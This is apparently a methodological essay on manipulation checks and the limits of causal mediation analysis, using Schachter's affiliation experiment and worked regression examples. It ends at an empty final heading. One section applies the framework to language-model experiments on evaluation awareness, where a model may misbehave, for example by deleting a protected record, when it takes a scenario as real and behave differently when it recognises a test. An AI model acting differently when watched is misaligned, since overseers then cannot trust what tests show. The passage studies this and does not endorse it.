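# Manipulation Checks as Mediators and the Limits of Causal Mediation Analysis

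## What a manipulation check is and what a claim about mechanism says

A manipulation check is a measure of whether an experimental treatment produced the state that the experimenter meant it to produce. Psychologists rely on these checks because they cannot directly control many of the states they study, such as anxiety, anger or trust. An experimenter can randomly assign people to watch a frightening film but cannot assign them fear. The experimenter can then ask a question like "How frightened do you feel?" to find out whether the film frightened them.

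Many experimenters then use the answers to argue that the film changed people's behaviour because it frightened them, and they offer the correlation between rated fear and behaviour as evidence. Methodologists call a state through which a treatment affects an outcome a mediator. Causal mediation analysis is the statistical theory of how much of an effect passes through a mediator and what assumptions are needed to estimate it. The basic difficulty is that the experimenter randomized the film but not the fear. Researchers who study AI language models face the same difficulty when they ask whether a model misbehaved because it took its situation to be real, or behaved well because it recognized a test.

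### Schachter's two comparisons

The social psychologist Stanley Schachter gave an early, clear example in *The Psychology of Affiliation* (1959). He hypothesized that anxious people want company. Macmillan's *Schacter's Affiliation Experiment*, a teaching note on a filmed version, describes the procedure. An investigator who claimed to come from a medical school's department of neurology and psychiatry told small groups of college women that they would receive electric shocks, though none of them did. Some groups saw an ominous shock generator and heard that the shocks would be painful. Other groups saw no generator and heard that the shocks would feel more like a tickle or a tingle. The investigator then announced a ten-minute delay, and each woman marked on a questionnaire whether she would rather wait alone in a small room or with the others in a classroom, and how strongly she felt about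 it.

After the threat and before the choice, Schachter had the participants rate their anxiety on a scale, which was the manipulation check. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) reports that the threat raised anxiety in the first experiment but produced no significant increase overall in the follow-ups. In some of these studies, the randomized groups also did not differ significantly in their wish for company. Schachter then ignored the assigned conditions and grouped the participants by their own ratings, comparing those he called "truly anxious" with those who were relatively calm. The anxious participants wanted company significantly more.

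Random assignment made the first comparison convincing. Schachter decided by chance who would hear which description, so nervous people, sociable people and people with a bad memory of an electric shock all had the same chance of landing in either group. Wilson, Westgate and Aronson (2025) explain in *The Art of Experimentation in the Laboratory and Online* that such characteristics spread about evenly between groups when the sample is large enough. Any difference in the outcome is then probably due to the treatment. If the women who expected painful shocks wanted more company, the description of the shocks was probably the reason.

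The regrouping removed that protection. Wilson and colleagues call the procedure an "internal analysis" and use Schachter as their example. Many participants who had heard the mild description rated themselves more anxious than some who had heard the severe one. The high-anxiety group therefore included both women made anxious by the threat and women who would have been anxious anyway, and people who become anxious easily may differ from others in many other ways. Schachter reasoned correctly that if anxiety and affiliation were unrelated, anxious and calm women should not differ in affiliation. The difference he found shows that the two are related, but not whether anxiety made anyone seek company.

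An invented case shows how the second comparison can mislead. Suppose that the threat has no effect on anything and that anxiety has no effect on the wish for company. Each of two randomized groups contains 40 outgoing people and 60 reserved ones. Outgoing people talk freely about their feelings and like company, so 30 of the 40 rate themselves highly anxious and 30 of the 40 choose company. Of the 60 reserved people, 15 give a high rating and 18 choose company. Within each personality type, high and low raters choose company at the same rate. In both groups 48 people out of 100 choose company, so the randomized comparison correctly shows no effect. But when all 200 people are pooled and sorted by rating, outgoing people make up 60 of the 90 high raters and only 20 of the 110 low raters. As a result, 54 of the high raters (60 percent) choose company, against 42 of the low raters (38 percent).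 That gap would be statistically significant on an ordinary test, although anxiety did nothing to produce it.

Outgoingness in this example is a confounder, a cause shared by two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Sex is a plausible real confounder. Rofé and Lewin (1988), in *Social Comparison or Utility*, repeated the main features of Schachter's procedure with both sexes. Women rated their anxiety at 3.49 on average on a five-point scale and men at 2.76, and they cite several earlier studies in which men showed a weaker tendency to seek company. In a mixed sample, sorting people by rated anxiety therefore also sorts them partly by sex. Schachter's filmed session included only women, which removes sex as a confounder but leaves any others.

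The trouble can also arise when a treatment works. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) discusses an experiment by Brader and colleagues in which people read a news story about immigration. The researchers randomized the story's tone and the ethnicity of the man pictured, measured the readers' anxiety, and then asked whether immigration should rise or fall. Readers who saw a Latino man and a negative story reported the most anxiety and the most opposition to immigration, so the treatment changed both their anxiety and their opinions. But the researchers did not assign the readers' anxiety. People who worry easily may have opposed immigration more for reasons unrelated to how the story made them feel.

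### Kinds of check

Experimenters use "manipulation check" for several measures of different things, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

An attention check tests whether the participant noticed the treatment. Hauser and colleagues describe a well-known version by Oppenheimer and colleagues, which appears to ask what sports a person plays. A long introductory paragraph contains an instruction to ignore the list of sports and click somewhere else. Over 30 percent of the participants ticked a sport anyway, and the experimental treatment affected only those who had followed the instruction. Such a check measures whether participants read carefully, not what careful readers went on to feel or believe.

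A comprehension check tests whether the participant took in what the treatment was supposed to convey. Schachter could have asked, "How strong will the shocks be?" A woman who answers "very painful" has understood the investigator, but she may still be calm because she does not believe the warning or because pain does not bother her much.

Schachter did ask about the intended state itself. *Making inferential leaps*, a methodological article on such checks, describes them as measures of the focal construct, the hypothetical state that the experiment is about and that the manipulation should change. Ideally the manipulation changes nothing else, so careful experimenters also measure states that should stay the same. Hauser and colleagues give the example of a film that makes people sad, as intended, but also makes them hostile to the experimenter for showing it. If the group that saw the film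 then behaves differently, experimenters cannot tell from a sadness rating alone which of the two feelings was responsible.

A mediator measure is meant to capture the state that the researcher believes carries the effect, which need not be the state the treatment was built to change. In another of Hauser and colleagues' examples, attractive speakers persuade people better than unattractive ones, and a researcher thinks this happens because attractive people seem more intelligent. The researcher would check the manipulation by asking how attractive the speaker looked and measure the mediator by asking how intelligent the speaker seemed. The two questions are easy to keep apart here because the treatment varies a visible feature of the speaker.

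A manipulation check and a measure of a mediator are much harder to keep apart when the treatment is a threat and the hypothesis is about anxiety, because the same anxiety rating can serve as both. To check the manipulation, the experimenter compares the average rating between the randomized groups. To study mediation, the experimenter relates each person's rating to that person's outcome, a relation that random assignment does not support as it does the comparison of averages.

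### How the check became an explanation

The original advice was to check manipulations as a precaution. Leon Festinger, one of the founders of experimental social psychology, warned in 1953 that experimenters could rarely assume that their operations would succeed or would match the concept they had in mind. A check is most useful when an experiment finds no effect. A methods textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of happy or sad film music that fails to change how many happy or sad childhood events people recall. Mood may have no effect on memory, or the music may not have changed anyone's mood, and a mood rating helps to decide between the two.

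The use of the check as an explanation owes a good deal to a 1986 paper by Reuben Baron and David Kenny, which set out regression analyses for testing whether one variable affects another through a third. Spencer, Zanna and Fong (2005), in *Establishing a causal chain*, grant that the paper filled an important gap but regret that it became a model of what a social psychology experiment had to look like to appear in a leading journal. An experimenter who had already included a manipulation check now had a variable to test as the mediator.

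Lench, Taylor and Bench (2014), in *An alternative approach to analysis of mental states in experimental social cognition*, make the step explicit. They note that experimenters can manipulate mental states only indirectly, and that the usual procedure stops at comparing average check responses between conditions. They propose also testing whether the check response is related to the outcome, which they expect to strengthen causal inferences. The added test has some value, because a treatment can raise both anxiety and affiliation without the two being connected, and an experimenter who compares only averages will not notice. But the test closely resembles Schachter's regrouping, with a regression line in place of two groups, and confounders distort it in the same way. Hauser and colleagues make the same comparison and conclude that the evidence remains correlational even when the treatment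 was randomized.

Hauser and colleagues reviewed every empirical article that five psychology journals published in 2015 and the first two months of 2016. Of 614 articles, 204 (33 percent) used at least one manipulation check, and 180 used a verbal check that always came at the same point in the procedure. Practice varied widely between fields. Checks appeared in 22 of 35 articles in the attitudes and social cognition section of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, but in only 29 of 194 in the general journal *Psychological Science*. Hauser and colleagues coded whether a check was present and what form it took, but did not count how many researchers went on to treat the response as a mediator. The figures therefore show only how often researchers had the data to do so.

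Fayant, Sigall and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, surveyed social psychologists at an international meeting, and more than three quarters of them called a check necessary in a well-designed laboratory experiment. Fayant and colleagues regard the check as a "totem of experimental rigor". In their view, it cannot rule out alternative explanations of an effect, and including one raises confidence in the findings without good reason. They accept checks only in rare circumstances, such as pilot testing. That seems too strict where an experiment has found no effect, since a failed check can then point to a weak treatment, as in the case of the film music. Their objection is strongest where an experiment has found an effect, because the threat or any of the many things that came with it could have changed the outcome, and a high anxiety rating does not show which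 of them did.

### Potential outcomes and four effects

Statisticians use potential outcomes to say exactly what is missing. A potential outcome is the value a person would show under a given condition, whether or not that condition occurs. T is the treatment, with T = 1 for the severe threat and T = 0 for the mild one. M is the mediator, here anxiety, and Y is the outcome, here the wish for company. Each participant has two potential levels of anxiety, M(1) under the severe threat and M(0) under the mild one. She also has a potential outcome Y(t, m) for every combination of a threat t and an anxiety level m.

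The notation can describe combinations that no ordinary session produces. Y(1, M(0)) is the wish for company that a participant would show if she faced the severe threat but had the level of anxiety she would have had under the mild one. The table gives all four combinations for an imaginary participant whose anxiety would be 2 under the mild threat and 4 under the severe threat. For simplicity, her rating measures her anxiety perfectly.

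| Potential outcome | Threat | Anxiety (1 to 5) | Wish for company (0 to 10) | When an experimenter would see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(0, M(0)) | Mild | 2 | 3 | If she lands in the mild group |
| Y(1, M(1)) | Severe | 4 | 8 | If she lands in the severe group |
| Y(1, M(0)) | Severe | 2 | 5 | Never |
| Y(0, M(1)) | Mild | 4 | 4 | Never |

The total effect of the threat on this participant is the difference between the two outcomes that she could actually show:

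Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 8 − 3 = 5

The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the mediator moves from its untreated to its treated value and the treatment stays fixed at t:

Indirect effect = Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0))

With the severe threat (t = 1), this is 8 − 5 = 3. With the mild threat (t = 0), it is 4 − 3 = 1. The two differ because anxiety has a larger effect on this participant when the threat is severe.

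The direct effect is the part of the treatment's effect that does not pass through the mediator. It compares the two threats while anxiety stays at the level it would have under one of them:

Direct effect = Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t))

The direct effect is 5 − 3 = 2 with anxiety at its untreated level and 8 − 4 = 4 with anxiety at its treated level. Imai and colleagues point out that an indirect and a direct effect add up to the total effect only when they come from opposite values of t. The indirect effect under the severe threat is therefore added to the direct effect at the untreated level of anxiety (3 + 2 = 5), and the other pair gives 1 + 4 = 5. "Direct" here covers every route other than the chosen mediator, including curiosity or a desire to ask someone whether the experiment is legal, if the severe threat produces them.

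A fourth quantity resembles the direct effect and answers a different question. The controlled direct effect is the effect of the treatment when everyone's mediator has the same value m:

Controlled direct effect = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

The direct effect compares the threats while each participant keeps her own natural level of anxiety, which may be 2 for one woman and 4 for another. The controlled direct effect compares them while the experimenter holds every participant's anxiety at the same value m, such as 3. It would be the relevant effect for someone who planned to give every participant a calming drug. Each value of m has its own controlled direct effect.

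Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect does not always give the indirect effect. Suppose a second participant's anxiety is 2 whichever threat she hears. Her indirect effect is zero, because the threat does not change her anxiety. Suppose also that the severe threat raises her wish for company by 4 points when her anxiety is 2, but would raise it by only 1 point if something else had pushed her anxiety to 4. Her total effect is 4 and her controlled direct effect at m = 4 is 1, so the subtraction gives 3 even though her indirect effect is zero. The difference is due to an interaction, which means that the effect of the threat depends on the level of anxiety. Imai and colleagues make the general point that an interaction between treatment and mediator does not imply that the treatment works through the mediator.

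### Why randomizing the treatment is not enough

A participant who hears the severe description cannot also show what she would have done after the mild one, so one of her potential outcomes is always unobserved. Because participants are randomized, the mild group's mean estimates what the severe group's mean would have been after the mild description. The difference between the group means therefore estimates the average total effect of the threat, and the difference in mean anxiety estimates its average effect on anxiety.

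No group can stand in for Y(1, M(0)), because participants in the severe group show Y(1, M(1)), participants in the mild group show Y(0, M(0)), and there is no third group. Some women in the severe group may have the same anxiety under either threat, so that their observed outcome equals Y(1, M(0)), but the experimenter cannot tell who they are without also knowing what their anxiety would have been under the mild threat. The indirect effect under the severe threat is the difference between Y(1, M(1)) and Y(1, M(0)), so the experimenter cannot learn it by randomizing T alone.

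Two imaginary populations illustrate this. In both, the mild group averages 2 on anxiety and 3 on the wish for company, and the severe group averages 4 and 8. In the first population, the severe threat increases the wish for company only through anxiety. If the women could hear the severe threat and stay as calm as they would have been under the mild one, their average wish for company would be 3, so the average indirect effect is 8 − 3 = 5. In the second population, the women want company because they hope to find out from the others what is going on, and anxiety is a by-product. Keeping them calm would leave this unseen average at 8, so the indirect effect is 8 − 8 = 0. The two populations have the same group means, and they also have the same correlation between anxiety and affiliation inside each group if women in the second population who are anxious by temperament also happen to be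 sociable.

More participants would not help, because the two populations would yield the same data at any sample size. Imai and colleagues prove a version of this when the mediator and outcome are both binary. They derive the full range of average indirect effects compatible with an experiment that randomizes only the treatment. The range always includes zero, so such an experiment cannot even establish whether the indirect effect is positive or negative without further assumptions.

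### Three claims in one sentence

"The threat made people seek company by making them anxious" contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the treatment changed the state, meaning that M(1) differs from M(0), at least on average. A manipulation check tests this claim, and random assignment supports the comparison. It is still uncertain whether the rating measures anxiety or, for instance, the participant's polite guess about what the investigator would like to hear.

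Another claim is that the state affects the outcome, meaning that for a given threat, Y(t, m) changes when m changes. This concerns what would happen if something directly changed only people's anxiety. Schachter's regrouping was an attempt to support this claim, but a correlation between ratings and choices cannot support it unless the people who gave high ratings were otherwise like those who gave low ones.

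The remaining claim, the one about mechanism, is that the treatment's effect passed through the state, so that Y(t, M(1)) differs from Y(t, M(0)). This does not follow from the other two claims when they hold only on average. Suppose the threat makes half the participants anxious, but their anxiety does not affect whether they seek company. The other half stay calm, but would seek company if something made them anxious. The threat then raises average anxiety, and raising everyone's anxiety would increase average affiliation, yet the threat does not lead anyone to seek company by making them anxious.

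The claim about mechanism also does not require a total effect. A threat might increase the wish for company through anxiety and reduce it by the same amount because people fear being seen to lose their nerve. The randomized groups would then show no difference in affiliation even though the indirect effect existed. So a null result like Schachter's does not refute the hypothesis. In his follow-ups, though, the threat produced little extra anxiety on average, so it could have had little effect on affiliation through anxiety.

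Rofé and Lewin found that rated anxiety and affiliation did not vary together. They placed 90 students in three conditions, with 15 men and 15 women in each. In the first, which followed Schachter, students faced very painful shocks after a wait of about 15 minutes. In the second, the shocks were to start at once, and students chose whether to receive them alone or with others. The third added a screen that showed everyone present each person's heart rate, blood pressure and breathing.

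Men's average anxiety ratings were 3.07, 2.60 and 2.60 across the three situations, with no significant differences, yet their preference for company dropped sharply after the first. Women's ratings were 2.93, 3.87 and 3.67. Their anxiety rose significantly from the first situation to the second, but their preference for company did not change significantly. In each group, then, the situation detectably changed either the state (anxiety) or the outcome (preference for company), but not both.

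This evidence is only suggestive. With 15 people per cell, a real difference can fail to reach significance. The later situations also changed what participants were choosing as well as how they felt, since waiting with others differs from being shocked in front of them. Rofé and Lewin explain the men's behaviour by a fear of embarrassment. This is also a claim about a mediator, and they acknowledge that they did not measure the costs and benefits participants perceived.

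### The same structure in a language model

An experiment on a language model can have the same three parts. The treatment is a cue in the scenario, such as a sentence stating that the system is live and handles real customers, which the researcher randomly includes in some runs and omits from others. The outcome is misbehaviour, such as deleting a record that the instructions protect. The check is a statement the model makes about the scenario, such as "this is probably a test" or "these appear to be real customers", in its written reasoning or in answer to a direct question. The supposed mediator is whatever the model internally represents about its situation. Researchers call a model's recognition of a test "evaluation awareness", which is "verbalized" when it appears in the written reasoning.

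A researcher might sort the transcripts by that statement and find more misbehaviour where the model wrote that the scenario was real. This repeats Schachter's regrouping, with runs in place of people. The researcher randomized the cue but not the statement. Some prompts may draw out longer reasoning, which leaves more room for remarks about the scenario and may also change what the model does next. If the model generates text by random sampling, its reasoning can also differ from run to run, and an early difference can lead to both the remark and the misbehaviour.

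A researcher can run the same model on the same scenario thousands of times with the cue and thousands of times without it, and so estimate how often it misbehaves under each condition. A psychologist can't do this with a human participant, who will already know about the shocks after the first run. But repetition fills in only the first two rows of the table. No number of ordinary runs will show Y(1, M(0)), the model's behaviour when the cue is present but its internal representation of the situation is what it would have been without the cue.

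## Testing a check response as a mediator, and why the test can pass when the mechanism is absent

Researchers cannot observe Y(1, M(0)) for any group in an ordinary experiment, so they usually estimate the indirect effect with regressions. The standard procedure, from Baron and Kenny's 1986 paper, requires only each participant's treatment, answer to the check and outcome.

### The three regressions

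A regression is an equation that predicts one variable from one or more others. Each coefficient is the average difference in the predicted variable between people who differ by one unit on one predictor and are equal on the rest. The procedure uses three regressions:

M = constant + aT + error

Y = constant + cT + error

Y = constant + c′T + bM + error

The coefficient a is the difference in mean check response between the randomized groups. If a is significant, researchers conclude that the treatment produced the state. The coefficient c is the difference in mean outcome between the groups, which estimates the total effect. In the third regression, researchers read b as the effect of the state on the outcome with treatment held constant, and c′ as the direct effect of the treatment.

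Researchers then multiply a by b to get the indirect effect. If the threat adds one point of anxiety, and each point of anxiety adds half a point to the wish for company, the threat should add half a point to that wish through anxiety. When all three regressions use the same participants, c equals c′ + ab exactly, so the coefficient on T falls by ab from the second regression to the third. Researchers call it "complete mediation" when c′ is near zero and "partial mediation" when c′ is smaller than c but not near zero.

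Baron and Kenny required a, b and c all to differ significantly from zero. In *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) point out that the test of c is unnecessary, since a direct effect in the opposite direction can cancel an indirect effect. The more serious problem is with b, which is estimated by comparing people whose mediator values the experimenter did not assign.

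### A worked case in which the state does nothing

Suppose that Schachter's experiment works as follows, with anxiety and the wish for company both measured from their averages in the mild group:

M = T + U + e

Y = 0.5T + U + f

T is again 1 for the severe threat and 0 for the mild one. U is how lonely a woman was before she arrived. Loneliness makes women more anxious in the laboratory and also directly increases their wish for company. e and f stand for everything else that affects anxiety and the wish for company. U, e and f are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and are independent of each other and of T. The severe threat adds half a point to the wish for company because women want to ask each other what is going on. M does not appear in the equation for Y, so anxiety has no effect on the wish for company.

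Random assignment gives both groups the same average U, e and f. Mean anxiety therefore differs by 1 between the groups, and the mean wish for company differs by 0.5, so a = 1 and c = 0.5. Both coefficients correctly estimate causal effects.

The coefficient b depends on how M and Y vary together among women who heard the same threat. It equals their covariance within a group divided by the variance of M within a group. Inside a group, M varies because of U + e and Y varies because of U + f. They share only U, so their covariance is the variance of U, which is 1. The variance of M is 1 + 1 = 2. So:

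b = 1 / 2 = 0.5

ab = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

c′ = c − ab = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

The product equals the whole effect of the threat, so the estimated direct effect of T is zero. A researcher following the procedure would report that anxiety completely mediated the effect. But Y(t, m) is 0.5t + U + f for every m, so the true indirect effect, Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0)), is zero for every woman, and the true direct effect is 0.5.

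A real direct effect of 0.5 disappears when we compare women in the two groups whose anxiety is exactly 1. In the mild group, U + e must equal 1. Since U and e vary equally, loneliness (U) supplies half of that on average, so these women's average wish for company is 0.5. In the severe group, the threat supplies the one point of anxiety, so U + e must equal 0. These women are of average loneliness, and their average wish for company is 0.5, all of it from the threat. The two sets of women want company equally only because those in the mild group are lonelier. Comparing women of equal anxiety has removed the balance in loneliness that randomization created.

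Suppose the experimenter could set each woman's anxiety directly, with a perfect drug given in random doses. Anxiety would then be unrelated to loneliness. The covariance between M and Y within a group would be 0, and so would b. Women with a high dose and women with a low dose would want company equally. An experimenter who instead measured loneliness beforehand and added it to the third regression would also get the right answer.

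| Analysis | Coefficient on M | Coefficient on T |
|---|---|---|
| Regression of Y on T and M | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same regression with U added | 0 | 0.5 |
| Regression of Y on T and M when the experimenter sets M at random | 0 | 0.5 |
| True effects in the equation for Y | 0 | 0.5 |

The result looks tidy only because of the numbers chosen. If the threat's real direct effect were 0.8, b would still be 0.5, c′ would be 0.3 and the researcher would report partial mediation. The product ab would stay at 0.5 because it depends on the threat's effects on anxiety and loneliness, which have not changed.

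A larger sample makes the mistake more convincing. With 200 women split evenly, the standard errors of a and c are both 0.20 and that of b is about 0.06, so all three coefficients pass the usual significance test in a typical sample. The 95 percent interval for ab would run from roughly 0.27 to 0.73. With 20,000 women, it would narrow to 0.48 to 0.52. Adding participants reduces the error due to chance, which brings the estimate closer to 0.5 rather than to 0.

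Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment with a plausible confounder U. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley showed students one of two newscasts, identical except for the story about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public order version raised the importance that students gave to public order by 0.67 points (standard error 0.30) and lowered their tolerance for the Klan by 0.54 (standard error 0.34). Nelson and colleagues thought that the first change helped to explain the second. But Imai and colleagues note that conservative citizens tend to worry more about public order and are in some instances more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. Political ideology could therefore affect both measures within each group. It would push b upwards, while the hypothesis predicts a negative b, so this confounder would tend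 to hide the mechanism rather than create a false one.

### Sequential ignorability

The regression procedure is valid under an assumption that Imai and colleagues call sequential ignorability. Let X be the background traits that the researcher measured before the treatment, and read ⊥ as "is statistically independent of". The assumption has two parts:

(1) {Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T, given X = x

(2) Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t), given T = t and X = x

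Both must hold for every combination of treatments t and t′ and for all values of m and x. Every treatment, and every mediator value under each treatment, must also have some chance of occurring at each x.

Randomizing the treatment guarantees part (1), because random assignment cannot depend on how anxious a woman would become or how much she would want company.

Randomizing the treatment does not guarantee part (2), which requires the mediator to be as good as randomly assigned among people with the same treatment and the same measured traits. Within such a group, women who became anxious and women who stayed calm would have to be alike, on average, in how much company they would want at any given level of anxiety. The worked case violates part (2) because Y(t′, m) = 0.5t′ + U + f and M(t) = t + U + e both contain U. If loneliness is the only shared cause, including it in X makes part (2)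 hold, but real experimenters have no complete list of shared causes.

Imai and colleagues prove that if both parts hold, the data determine the average indirect effect, whatever the shape of the relations between the variables. The researcher finds the mean outcome at each level of the mediator among people with treatment t. She then weights each mean by how much more common that level is under T = 1 than under T = 0, and adds them up. When the relations are linear and the treatment does not alter the mediator's effect, the calculation reduces to ab. If the treatment does alter it, the third regression also needs a term kTM, and the indirect effect becomes a(b + kt), which may differ between the two treatments. So the multiplication is sound, and a critic of a mediation claim should question part (2).

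The experiment's data cannot confirm part (2), because it relates a woman's anxiety under one threat to her wish for company under the other, and each woman experiences only one threat. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, notes that researchers cannot falsify such a "cross-world" assumption. They could make it true by randomizing the mediator, but then the experiment would no longer show how the treatment changes the mediator.

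### Confounders that the treatment changes

A researcher can, in principle, measure loneliness before the experiment and adjust for it. But adjustment is not enough when the treatment itself changes the confounder. For instance, a severe threat may change whether a woman believes the investigator, and her belief may affect both her anxiety and her wish for company.

Statisticians call such a variable a "recanting witness". *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) explains that it lies on two routes. Here the threat affects the wish for company both through belief alone, which is part of the direct effect, and through belief and then anxiety, which is part of the indirect effect. To work out Y(1, M(0)), a researcher must use the belief each woman would have under the severe threat for the first route and the belief she would have under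 the mild threat for the second.

An invented example shows why measuring belief does not solve this. Believers score 1 on anxiety on average, and doubters score 0. Among believers, each point of anxiety adds a point to the wish for company. Doubters score 0 on the wish for company however anxious they are. In the mild group, 40% of the women believe the investigator, and in the severe group, 60% do. The average wish for company is therefore 0.4 in the mild group and 0.6 in the severe group, a total effect of 0.2.

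Two different populations would produce these figures. In the first, 40 women would believe either warning, and 20 more would believe only the severe one. In the second, the 40 who would believe the mild warning would find the severe one too lurid to believe, while the 60 who would doubt the mild warning would believe the severe one.

Suppose every woman in the first population faced the severe threat with the anxiety she would have had under the mild one. Forty believers would average 1 on both anxiety and the wish for company. The 20 converts would believe the investigator but average 0 on anxiety, and the other 40 women would be doubters, so both groups would average 0 on the wish for company. The overall average wish would be 0.4, which makes the indirect effect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the same as the total effect. Under the same assumption, all 60 believers in the second population would average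 0 on anxiety and the rest would be doubters, so the average wish for company would be 0. The indirect effect would then be 0.6, three times the total effect, and the direct effect would be −0.4.

Even with perfect measures of belief, anxiety and the wish for company, an experimenter would see the same data from both populations at any sample size. The populations differ only in how each woman's belief under one threat is related to her belief under the other, and the experimenter can observe only one of those beliefs in each woman.

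The effects can be estimated under stronger assumptions. *Non-agency interventions* cites Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele, who showed that one such assumption is that the treatment changes the confounder in only one direction. This would exclude the second population, because no woman could lose her belief on hearing the severe threat. Robins proposed a different assumption, that the controlled direct effect is the same at every level of the mediator. Imai and colleagues report that Petersen, Sinisi and van der Laan called this assumption "very restrictive and unrealistic". It fails in this example because anxiety has an effect only among believers.

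Some researchers instead estimate a different quantity, such as the effect that runs from the treatment to the mediator to the outcome without passing through the confounder. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) reviews how to estimate this effect when researchers have observed the confounder and addresses the harder case in which they have not.

Another option is to imagine giving each person a mediator value drawn at random from the values that similar people would show under one treatment. Researchers can estimate the resulting "interventional" effect even when the treatment changes a confounder, as long as they have measured it. But Miles shows that this effect can differ from zero when the treatment affects nobody through the mediator. Suppose the threat makes half the participants anxious without changing their wish for company, while the other half stay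 calm but would want company more, by one point, if they were anxious. Nobody's wish for company rises through anxiety. Under random draws, half of the calm people would receive an anxious value, and the average wish for company would rise by a quarter of a point. An interventional effect can help predict what a policy would do, but it does not establish that the treatment worked through the mediator.

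These confounders are especially worrying in psychology because a strong manipulation rarely changes only one state. Miles observes that even a well-controlled randomized experiment cannot rule them out.

### A second state, and answers that follow the outcome

The treatment may also change a second state that alone produces the effect on the outcome. Trafimow (2020), in *Why Aviation Researchers Often Should Eschew Manipulation Checks*, imagines an experiment in which pilots receive a cognitive prime meant to make them more alert and then perform better on a flight simulator. A journal editor rejects the paper because it did not check alertness, and suggests that the prime may have increased the pilots' motivation instead. Trafimow replies that a successful alertness check would not answer this objection, because the prime could have raised both alertness and motivation while only motivation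 improved performance.

Relating the alertness ratings to performance would not answer the editor either. Suppose U is how keen a pilot generally is, and motivation is 0.5T + U. Alertness is T + U + e, and performance is motivation plus f, or 0.5T + U + f. These are the same two equations as in the case of the lonely women, so the researcher would again find b = 0.5, c′ = 0 and ab = 0.5, and would report complete mediation by alertness even though alertness had no effect on performance.

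Measuring motivation as well could expose the mistake. If the measure were perfect, adding it to the third regression would reduce the coefficient on alertness to 0. Trafimow considers a simpler test, showing that the prime leaves motivation unchanged, but warns that readers may blame a null result on a poor measure or a small sample. He adds that such a measure is no longer a manipulation check, since the researcher includes it to test a particular rival explanation and hopes to find no effect. This seems the better use of an extra question, at least where critics can name the rival explanation.

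The outcome can also cause the check response, the reverse of what the researcher supposes. Hauser and colleagues describe participants who punish another person in an experiment, are then asked how angry they were, and may infer from having punished someone that they must have been angry. Suppose a provocation raises punishment, with Y = 0.5T + f, and participants then report an anger of M = Y + e. Here a and c are both 0.5. Within a group the covariance of M and Y is 1 and the variance of M is 2, so b = 0.5 and ab = 0.25. A researcher would conclude that anger mediated half the effect of the provocation. If participants based their answers more closely on what they had done, so that e had a variance of 0.25, b would be 0.8 and anger would appear to mediate four fifths of the effect.

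Asking the check question before measuring the outcome prevents this error, although the timing of a check raises other difficulties. The regressions cannot detect the error because they do not show which variable came first. Trafimow used mediation analysis to compare two plainly false hypotheses about planets. One was that a planet's mass causes its velocity, which in turn causes its kinetic energy and momentum. The other was that its velocity causes its mass, which in turn causes the same two quantities. The results strongly contradicted the first hypothesis and strongly supported the second.

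### The dispute over using checks as mediators

Lench and colleagues defend testing a check against the outcome because the test can expose a treatment that produced the state and the outcome separately. Han and Lee (2024) explain in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* that this procedure, known as the total manipulation check, treats the check response as a mediator and tests ab. Lench and colleagues use it only when the treatment has affected the outcome, and they do not interpret the difference between complete and partial mediation. Han and Lee cite six studies that adopted the procedure.

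In *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks* (2003), the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe had made a related complaint about wasted data. He found that researchers who studied guilt appeals commonly reported that a message made people feel guilty and whether it persuaded them, but not whether the people who felt guiltier were more persuaded. He found the same pattern in research on how people respond to health threats. For each perceived state, reviews of that field covered 24 to 33 cases on whether messages changed it, but only 10 to 25 on whether it was associated with persuasion.

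O'Keefe wanted researchers to stop calling such measures manipulation checks and to analyse them as possible mediators. He argued that if a researcher writes one message longer than another, she can confirm the difference by counting the words, and readers' impressions of length cannot establish it. The advice to report the missing relation is good. But for researchers interested mainly in how a state relates to persuasion, O'Keefe recommended analysing that relation directly and ignoring which message people had received. This is Schachter's internal analysis, and it gives up the comparison between message groups, which is the only one that randomization protects from confounding.

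The best-known argument against this procedure predates it. Sigall and Mills made the argument in 1998, and Fayant and colleagues, who include Harold Sigall, restate it. If nobody can think of another explanation for an effect, a successful check adds nothing to the favoured explanation and a failed check does not overturn it. If there are other explanations, a successful check does not rule them out, and a failed check still does not decisively refute the favoured one. Sigall and Mills extended the argument to mediators because, they reasoned, checking a mediator is much like checking an independent variable.

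Fayant and colleagues point out that a check can fail because its question is a poor measure, and that checks were never designed to test rival explanations. The 101 researchers in their survey also read a summary of an experiment on whether likeable speakers are more persuasive. Among those whose summary mentioned no manipulation check, 71 percent said that adding one would allow the researcher to conclude that likeability was the cause. Among those whose summary reported a successful check, only 40 percent said that it allowed this conclusion. Researchers seem to expect a check to justify more than they think it does once it is reported. The survey gives only weak support to the worry that checks inflate confidence, because average certainty about the cause was 5.12 out of 10 with a check and 4.53 without one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

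Hauser and colleagues reply to Lench and colleagues that the added evidence is still only correlational, and that testing the link between the state and the outcome requires a further manipulation. *Meaningful Mediation*, an article on mediation analysis in marketing and social psychology, also calls this link the "weakest link" because it is correlational. The article lists five conditions that the link must meet to support a causal inference, and a survey of published studies found that researchers almost completely neglected four of them.

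Lench and colleagues are right that a researcher learns more by testing the link between the check and the outcome than by ignoring it. Hauser and colleagues are also right that this test shows much less than manipulating the state would. If Sigall and Mills mean that a check can never favour one explanation over another, they seem too dismissive, because evidence can do this without excluding the alternatives. In practice, the mistake is to write "mediated" in an abstract on the basis of the correlation alone.

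### What the correlation adds and what its absence means

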